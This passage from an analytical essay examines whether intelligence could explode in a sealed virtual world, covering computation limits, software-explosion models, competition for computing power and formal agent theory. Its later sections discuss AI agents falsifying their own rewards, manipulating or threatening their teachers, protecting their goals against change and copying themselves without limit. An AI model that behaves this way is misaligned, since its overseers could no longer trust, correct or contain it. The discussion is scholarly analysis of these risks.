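He gave three reasons to expect limited growth even without such precautions. One is that the inhabitants' speed and capacity depend on the host computer, so even if they improve themselves, they can't exceed what it can run.

Another problem is the amount of computation needed to simulate physics in detail. To describe exactly the joint quantum state of 50 particles, each with only two possible states, an ordinary computer generally has to store 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁵. For 300 particles it needs about 10⁹⁰ numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hutter assumes that a computer could calculate everything in nature, but this doesn't imply that it could do so with a practical amount of time and memory. Chemists use approximations, which they test against real experiments. The inhabitants of a sealed world could use the same approximations,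 but they couldn't test them on a substance that the builders had never examined.

Builders can avoid much of this computation by giving the world a simple physics and running the agents' minds as separate programs, as many video games do, but this creates the third difficulty. If the inhabitants opened up their own heads, they wouldn't find the processes that control their behaviour. Chalmers expects them to become Cartesian dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the material world. They would also have trouble improving minds that they couldn't find. They could build computers inside their world and design AI on those, but the host would have to simulate the computers too. If each step of a simulated computer takes the host 1,000 steps, a mind on that computer would need an algorithm 1,000 times as efficient as its designers' to keep up with them. Chalmers says the builders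 would have to give the agents special access to their own processes, such as a way to monitor and reprogram them directly.

Chalmers concluded that an intelligence explosion in a virtual world may be limited, at least while our own computing power is limited. He thought this might be a good thing, since people could study early AIs without worrying about an explosion. If they disliked what they found, they could slow the simulation down instead of switching it off, which might amount to genocide if its inhabitants were conscious.

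His reasons are less of a problem for Hutter's scenario, in which the host computer keeps getting faster. The lack of access is also a design choice, and anyone who wanted an explosion would provide access. The problem of simulating physics is harder to avoid, because more computing power makes a simulation more detailed without making it more accurate about things nobody has observed.

### How slowly information grows in a sealed world

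One can put a number on the shortage of data. The algorithmic information in something is *K*, the length of the shortest program that describes it. In a sealed world without true randomness, the starting state *s*₀, the program *F* and the number of steps *n* determine the state *s*ₙ, so a program that contains all three can print it. The shortest program that prints it can't be longer than this one, so

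*K*(*s*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*F*, *s*₀) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + *c*

Here *K*(*F*, *s*₀) is the information in the world's program and starting state, which never changes. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, the next term counts the bits needed to mark where *n* ends, and *c* is a constant for the few remaining instructions. The same bound applies if *n* counts generations and there is a rule for recognising when a new one begins, because the program can then run the world until the *n*th generation appears.

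After a quadrillion generations, the terms that contain *n* come to about 61 bits. After a billion times as many generations, they come to about 92, which is roughly what a computer uses to store a twelve-letter word. By comparison, a human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so a world that begins with a thousand uploads might start with something like 10¹⁸ bits and would end with almost exactly the same amount.

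A single inhabitant can contain slightly more information than the whole population, because a program that prints only her must also specify which inhabitant she is. Picking her out of a trillion takes about 40 bits.

A device that generates true random numbers would get around the bound, since each coin toss adds about one bit. But the coin tosses wouldn't tell the inhabitants anything about the world outside. Shannon's theory expresses this with a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *W* be any outside fact that the inhabitants don't yet know for certain. If nothing more comes in, then

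*I*(*W*; *s*ₙ) ≤ *I*(*W*; *s*₀)

so no later generation can know more about *W* than the starting state revealed. If someone outside tosses a fair coin after sealing the world, even a superintelligence inside can do no better than guess.

Limited information also limits ability in one respect. In 2006 Shane Legg proved that a sufficiently powerful predictor must itself be complex. The proof uses the same trick as the evaders in Hibbard's guessing game. For any predictor, a slightly longer program can copy it and output the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a description of up to a million bits must therefore contain about a million bits. In a sealed world without randomness, this limit on what a predictor can learn rises only with the logarithm of the generation number.

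### Getting better without new data

The bound doesn't settle whether intelligence can explode in a sealed world, because a mind can become more skilful by computing longer with the same information. Hibbard's game, for example, ranks predictors by the computing time of the evaders they can defeat. One short program can produce the predictor for any level, given only the level number *n*, though higher levels need more computing power. If each generation builds the predictor for the next level, their information grows only logarithmically, well within the bound, while their intelligence on Hibbard's measure rises by one each time.

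In 2017 DeepMind taught AlphaZero to play chess without showing it any human games. The program was given the rules and began with random moves. It played 44 million games against itself, on thousands of specialised processors, and trained a neural network on the results. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a later match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

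The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and in a sense they already determine which moves are good. Someone who had the training program and a program to generate its random numbers could describe the finished player by adding only the number of training steps. By the measure *K*, training added hardly any information to AlphaZero, yet it went from moving its pieces at random to beating nearly everyone.

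This kind of learning works wherever the learner can check its own results. The inhabitants of a sealed world could make progress in mathematics, because they can check proofs, and in programming, because they can run programs. They could perhaps also improve the design of minds by testing new designs on hard problems. But practice improves only what the rules reward. If DeepMind had programmed the knight's moves incorrectly, AlphaZero would have become very good at a game other than chess. Similarly, inhabitants who learned medicine on simulated patients would learn the simulation's errors, and would not discover them until they treated real patients. Hutter gives new physics as an example of something that would be harder or impossible to discover in a virtual world.

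Whether this ignorance counts against their intelligence depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards an agent for learning quickly in many environments, however little it knows beforehand. AIXI, which gets the highest score, starts without any facts about its particular environment and has quite a short mathematical definition. Inhabitants could practise learning in unfamiliar environments by building small simulated worlds with different laws and putting newcomers in them. Heylighen is probably right that they would lack much of what a human knows about the real world, but that is a weaker claim than his claim that they could not become intelligent.

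### An explosion without new computers

Without new hardware, a sealed world would have to rely on better algorithms. Hutter doubts that these would be enough for an intelligence explosion, but one can easily prove only the weaker claim that intelligence on a computer with fixed memory and speed has a maximum. The fixed memory can hold only finitely many different programs, and the fixed speed limits how many steps each can take before it has to decide. On any given measure of intelligence, one of those programs scores at least as high as all the others.

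This rules out infinite intelligence, but an explosion only requires a rapid rise far beyond the human level. The best program for a large computer might be far more intelligent than any human. There is some evidence of room for improvement. The estimates that Hutter cites put the human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which comes to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations in thirty years. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶. If the brain estimates are roughly right, people manage to grow up and learn a profession with a tenth of that computing or less. (Evolution did some of the work in advance, so the comparison flatters the brain.)

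Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made the case for a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. The answer depends largely on *r*, the return to research effort. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles *r* times. (In the growth equation that compared research labour with the rising difficulty of new ideas, *r* is *λ* divided by *β*.)

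If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same computers can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work but has four times the labour, so it takes half as long. If *r* is ½, doubling the research makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows the effect on the software itself, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and that the AIs never duplicate each other's work.

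| Return *r* | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The first few take only slightly longer with *r* at 0.8 than at 1.2, but all ten take over nine years longer. If the trend in either of the last two rows continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite, after 4.6 years with *r* at 1.2 and after 1.7 years with *r* at 2. This can't happen because software on a fixed computer has a maximum efficiency, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, which ends a software explosion.

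Such an explosion would avoid the delay of building new computers. Developers would still have to train each new generation, which can now take months, but training time has no obvious minimum like the time needed to manufacture a chip. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, the same hardware can train it in half the time. Developers would have to use part of each gain to shorten training, leaving less for improving the models.

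Nobody knows *r* precisely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed a starting value between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They combined this with estimates of how much AI would initially speed up research and how far software is from its physical limits. This gave about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These percentages depend heavily on their own judgement, and the range for *r* allows for either an explosion or a rapid slowdown.

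### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The calculation leaves out that AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. To find out whether a new training method works, they usually have to train something with it. If the hardware is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers have to share the same number of experiments.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour and *C* the computing power available for experiments, both starting at 1. If the two are equally important at the start, the amount of research per year is

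*Q* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*. The table shows how much faster research goes if labour increases but computing doesn't.

| Elasticity *σ* | With 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | About 30 times | About 250,000 times |

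With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the pace of research, so a software explosion would soon end. With an elasticity of 1, an explosion is still possible, but only if *r* exceeds 2, because four times as much labour produces only twice as much research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory responds to this by buying far more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would easily be high enough to allow a software explosion.

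Their other model gave an elasticity close to zero. It assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its best models. Those models grew enormously over the same decade, so the extra computing allowed few additional experiments of that size, and labour and computing appear to be needed in nearly fixed proportions. Data from the same four companies therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether results from small experiments hold for large models. The sample is also small and dates from a time when no laboratory had close to a million researchers.

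### What AI research has shown so far

Software has improved quickly. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues examined more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (uncertainty range: five to fourteen months). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put models that had taken different tests on a common scale. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were somewhat higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

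It is less clear how much of this progress would have happened without new hardware. The earlier estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that the ones they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing, so part of what looks like better algorithms was a benefit of larger computers. This is evidence for Hutter's doubt, because a world on fixed hardware could not keep gaining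 that benefit.

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is rapidly taking over research work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its shared software in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

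Even if the figures are accurate, nobody can infer *r* or *σ* from them. If AI finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The models may also speed up work they don't lead, but Anthropic was adding computers during the same months, so its progress doesn't show what would have happened on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for an explosion. Their finding applies to the present, when people still do much of the research, but the case for a software explosion concerns what happens after people stop.

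### Fast researchers and slow results

An AI researcher waiting for an experiment is like Hutter's sped-up agent in an environment that has not sped up. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, and a test occupies the laboratory's computers for one real day, it waits 2.7 subjective years for the result. It can use that time to reanalyse old data, work out what each possible outcome would mean and design a smaller test. Hutter left open how far such thinking can replace new information. The dispute over *σ* is about much the same question, which Whitfill and Wu's two answers leave unclear.

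The problem is less serious for insiders who test software on a host that keeps getting faster, because their tests speed up with them. On a fixed host, every test takes computing power away from thinking. A faster host wouldn't speed up experiments in the real world, since bacteria would still grow at the same rate. At a speed ratio of a million, a six-month trial of a new drug would take half a million subjective years.

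## What competition among the inhabitants would produce

Not every inhabitant of the virtual world will want to design better successors. Hutter expects their intelligence to rise anyway, because they compete for computing power and the more capable competitors win. He thinks this could lead to a society of agents that come as close as their computers allow to AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on his measure.

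### The struggle for computing power

The people who build the first inhabitants can give them any goals they like, but Hutter argues that people will lose control of the goals once the inhabitants build others. Agents that want computing power will get more of it than agents that want something else, so they will spread and the others will die out. He expects them to limit their hostility only where that serves their own interests, much as countries have replaced some wars with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Such a world would be neither heaven nor hell, since the winners would enjoy the struggle and the losers would hate it.

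He thinks computing power would always be scarce because the inhabitants would quickly use up whatever there was. Easy copying makes this plausible. If an agent and all its copies each copy themselves once an hour, there are more than eight billion of them after 33 hours, and no factory could build computers that fast.

Hutter limits the argument to worlds with many fairly free inhabitants. A single mind would have no rivals. A society might also replace competition with cooperation by quickly removing anyone who broke the rules, but he suspects this would require a powerful world government and the loss of privacy and much individual freedom. Such worlds might be more peaceful. They may also be more common than he implies, because whoever is winning the competition has a strong reason to end it.

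### When copying beats thinking

Hutter calls the ability to survive and replicate a key trait of intelligence in a competitive world. He adds that it isn't enough, since bacteria are good at both and not very intelligent. This caveat weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the world's bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, while humans contain about 0.06 billion. Hutter also cites research finding that more intelligent people are richer and more powerful but have fewer children.

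Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal shares of the computing power. The thinkers run large minds and increase their holdings by 50 per cent a month. The copiers run tiny programs that do little except duplicate themselves, and increase theirs by 60 per cent a month. After 100 months, the copiers have about 635 times as much computing power as the thinkers. Selection favours the highest return on each unit of computing power, so a mind that uses twice as much as a smaller one has to gain more than twice as much to outgrow it.

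The ecologist Tom Ray built a small world of this kind, called Tierra, in 1990. Its inhabitants were programs that competed for memory and processing time, and they all descended from one self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions evolved that used other programs' copying routines. A program of only 22 instructions evolved later that could copy itself unaided, in less than a fifth of the steps its ancestor had needed. Ray could make selection favor small programs by having the host give every program the same amount of processing time, or large ones by having a program's share rise faster than its length.

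In Avida, a later system, selection favoured something more like thought because the designers rewarded it. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When it was the only one that earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50.

Competition will make the inhabitants more intelligent only if intelligence gives them an advantage in their world, and probably only if the intermediate steps do too. Inhabitants who can plan ahead might skip some of those steps. Intelligence would be an advantage if it helped them steal or guard computing power, or design better computers. Intelligent inhabitants might also exterminate those that merely copy themselves, as humans eradicated smallpox, but they might fail, as humans have with influenza.

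*Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan 2012) draws a similar distinction between power and intelligence. A powerful but stupid system might release tiny self-replicating machines that turn carbon into paperclips, while an intelligent system without such machines would have to invent better factories. If stupid replicators won the competition for computing power, outsiders would see an outward explosion without an explosion of intelligence.

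### Whether the winners would resemble AIXI

Hutter's conclusion that the inhabitants would approach AIXI also requires each individual's computing power to keep rising. Selection doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that wins more computing power can use it for a bigger mind or for more copies of its current one. If copies give it a greater advantage, the population grows while its members stay the same.

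Even if bigger minds win, they need not be general. AIXI does best on average across all computable environments, but the inhabitants compete in only one. An ability they never use still takes up memory, and selection tends to remove unused abilities, as it removed the eyes of many cave fish. A world of clever, changing rivals would reward some generality, since nobody could prepare for every rival in advance, but the inhabitants might still be much less general than AIXI.

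If the winners do resemble AIXI, one can study their society mathematically. Hutter lists questions that such a study might answer and offers guesses for some of them.

| Question | Hutter's guess |
|---|---|
| Would AIXI listen to a teacher? | Likely yes |
| Would it take drugs, meaning tamper with its own reward? | Likely no, because it would die and lose its later rewards |
| Would it copy itself? | Likely yes, if it believed that copies would serve its goals |
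| Would it kill itself? | Likely yes if raised to expect heaven afterwards, and no if raised to expect hell |
| Would limited versions of it improve themselves? | Likely yes, because this helps to increase reward |
| Would it manipulate or threaten teachers to get more reward? | Likely yes |

He leaves open whether it would be friendly or lazy, and how several AIXIs would get on with each other.

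Whether an agent would choose suicide depends on where zero lies on its reward scale. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter treated death as a state in which the agent receives a reward of zero forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying alive is never worse than dying. Subtracting 1 from every ordinary reward doesn't change which of two equally long lives is better, but life then brings at most zero, so an agent that could die would generally prefer to. Selection would quickly remove agents with the lower scale.

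### Agents that falsify their rewards

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined the question about drugs in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets an agent change the signals it receives from the environment, including its reward. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the highest reward at every step. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from signals it has made up.

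This is compatible with Hutter's guess, which depends on the drug being deadly. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, the box earns 1, and each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before. An honest agent that never dies can expect a total of 60. An agent that uses the box can expect 100 if it is equally safe, so Ring and Orseau are right about a safe drug. If using the box creates more than about a 0.67 per cent chance of dying at each step, the agent can expect less than 60, and Hutter is right.

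An agent using the box could also falsify only its reward and keep watching for threats. With its reward always at the maximum, it could gain only by surviving longer. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. In a competitive world such an agent would still want computing power to defend itself, so selection might not remove it. The inhabitants could then be formidable competitors even though their rewards no longer measured how well they were doing.

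### Agents that rewrite themselves

A reward maximiser would improve itself if this brought more reward, as Hutter expects, but it might also make itself stupid for the same reason. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring described the "Simpleton Gambit", an offer of maximum reward forever if the agent replaces its program with one too simple to do anything intelligent. A reward maximiser will accept if it believes the offer. A rival that wanted the agent's computing power might make such an offer dishonestly, so agents that accept too easily would not last long.

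Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it values the future. Tom Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, compared three ways of doing this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Suppose an agent whose goal is to clean as many rooms as possible could give itself a new goal that any future satisfies perfectly. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have by then, it makes the change and stops cleaning. If it judges by its present goal and foresees that the change would stop it cleaning, it refuses. If it judges by its present goal but ignores how the change would affect its later behaviour, it has no reason to avoid the change and may make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the second kind of agent.

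Even an agent that protects its goal perfectly can still use the delusion box if that goal is to receive a high reward signal. Hutter's guesses therefore also need an assumption about what the winners want, and selection favours only goals that help an agent survive and spread.

### Several AIXIs in one world

A society of AIXIs also has a logical problem. No program can run AIXI, so the computable environments that an AIXI considers don't include a world containing another AIXI. Limiting the agents' computing power doesn't remove the difficulty, because each would then need enough power to predict others as powerful as itself. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. A player who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability learns to predict the others if her initial beliefs give a nonzero probability to the strategies they use. But the best reply to the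 strategies she considers possible is often a strategy she doesn't consider, and her equally clever opponents may use it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is also one of these strategies, so the players' beliefs are consistent. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, makes the beliefs inconsistent, because the best reply to the larger set is no longer in the set.

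Leike and colleagues repaired the theory with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own behaviour. This could create a paradox, since a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the other digit. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random in such cases. The program then outputs each digit with a probability of exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong. Programs that use the oracle can generate environments containing other agents that also use it, so each agent can consider the possibility that the others are like itself.

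Even so, the agents may learn to play badly. In the game of matching pennies, the first player wins if both pennies show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always shows heads, the first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Leike and colleagues show that this may continue forever if each player expects that departing from its routine would bring endless zero reward. The same expectation can make a lone AIXI do nothing.

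Thompson sampling solves this problem by adding randomness. The agent picks one possible world at random, favouring those it believes more likely, acts for a while as if it lived there, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if every agent does this in any computable world, the probability that each is playing almost as well as it could against the others approaches 1. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the earlier paper had not fully proved the corresponding result for ordinary Bayesian agents in a repeated game whose rules the agents know. They supply the proof and also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

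These results answer only part of Hutter's question about how AIXIs would interact. They imply that the agents reach a state where none can gain much by changing strategy alone, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma this can mean cooperating forever or defecting forever. Hutter's argument also depends on agents copying themselves and dying, which the agents in the theorems don't do. A computer can get ever closer to the oracle's answers, but it can't calculate how close it is.

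### Copies that cooperate

A newer theory suggests that copying could make the competition less hostile. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to an agent that considers itself part of the world it predicts. It predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe, so what it decides can be evidence about what similar agents will do. (Hutter is one of the contributors here too.)

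Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies. Say that each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *q*, it expects

3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from defecting.

Cooperating is better if *q*, the probability that the other player makes the same choice, is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two copies that know they are copies can put *q* close to 1, so they cooperate. Under standard game theory, both should defect, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting earns more whatever the other does. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents who resemble each other should treat their own choices as evidence of what the others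 will do.

There is also a proof that an AIXI agent will expect some resemblance among the inhabitants, because AIXI gives simpler worlds a higher starting probability. A thousand copies of one program have a much shorter description than a thousand different programs, so a world of copies starts with a higher probability.

Many inhabitants of a virtual world would be copies of the same person, so they would have better reason than most people to expect others to think as they do. Hutter suspects that lasting peace requires a strong government, but large families of copies might cooperate without one. It is less clear whether the families would cooperate with each other. A slightly altered copy could also exploit its relatives until they noticed the difference. Selection might then produce a few large factions instead of a society of lone competitors.

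### Cheap copies and the value of a life

Hutter expects copying to change the virtual world long before any singularity. Unless laws or technical protection prevented it, copying an inhabitant would take only enough memory and computing power to store and run the copy. People could modify the copies and try out new kinds of mind, so he predicts an explosion of diversity, with designed intelligences filling every economic niche. He quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's forecast of "a new Cambrian explosion of body and mind".

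This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that everyone will come to resemble AIXI. Diversity could last if different niches rewarded different abilities. But if one design were the best at most jobs, employers could copy it as often as they liked, which would make the population more uniform.

Hutter also predicts that a single life will lose value, much as physical labour became cheaper with machines and written knowledge with printing. He jokes that governments will stop paying his salary once a digital version of him does the research almost for free. People with backups might take up deadly hobbies, since they would lose a day at most. He thinks it may become ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs if they are abundant or have backups, and that laws against experimenting on them may never appear. Chalmers called Hutter's discussion of the social consequences "well-taken".

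Hutter is probably right about wages, since nobody will pay much for work that a copy can do for the price of its electricity. But that doesn't by itself make killing the copy acceptable. He believes that any sufficiently intelligent software is conscious, so the copy has something to lose however easily it can be replaced. How much a backup preserves depends on the speed ratio. If the host backs everyone up once per real day, a person running at human speed loses at most a day, but at a ratio of a million she could lose about 2,700 years, and whoever woke up from the backup would hardly be the same person. The inhabitants would therefore have to schedule backups by their own clocks before they could treat death as lightly as Hutter imagines.

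### Advanced minds without a self

Shanahan considers minds for which personal survival hardly matters. He borrows the philosopher John Campbell's imaginary creature, which often splits in two, with both halves inheriting its memories, and often merges with others. Shanahan adds calm periods between these events, long enough for a connected train of thought. Such creatures could do science, but they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. They would more naturally say "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Software could split and merge memories far more easily than an animal could.

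He expects a mind like this to leave behind the philosophical puzzles about self and world that trouble humans, a condition he calls "post-reflective". He sees no reason to expect such a mind to want to have offspring or modify itself. If every AI+ were post-reflective, the intelligence explosion could stop at AI+, because none of them would want to build AI++. He doesn't predict this, and he allows that machines might reach AI++ before they lose interest.

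Chalmers finds it striking that these advanced minds share the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that appeal to Shanahan. He jokes that, by the same reasoning, AI++ will certainly agree with him about dualism. He thinks such minds would more likely have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated.

Competition is a more serious problem for Shanahan's picture. If most inhabitants lost interest in copying themselves and a few didn't, the few would soon outnumber the rest. Minds that merged would also be at a disadvantage unless the merged mind earned more from its computing power than the separate minds had. Post-reflective minds could probably last only in a world that restrained competition, which is the kind of world Hutter set aside.

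Chalmers also mentions that the mathematician Burton Voorhees discussed differences in sensory as well as cognitive intelligence among advanced minds. Hutter's measure does not cover sensory intelligence, because it fixes in advance which signals an agent can receive and scores how well the agent uses them. A new sense, such as a direct view of all the traffic on the host computer, might completely change an inhabitant's life without improving her reasoning.
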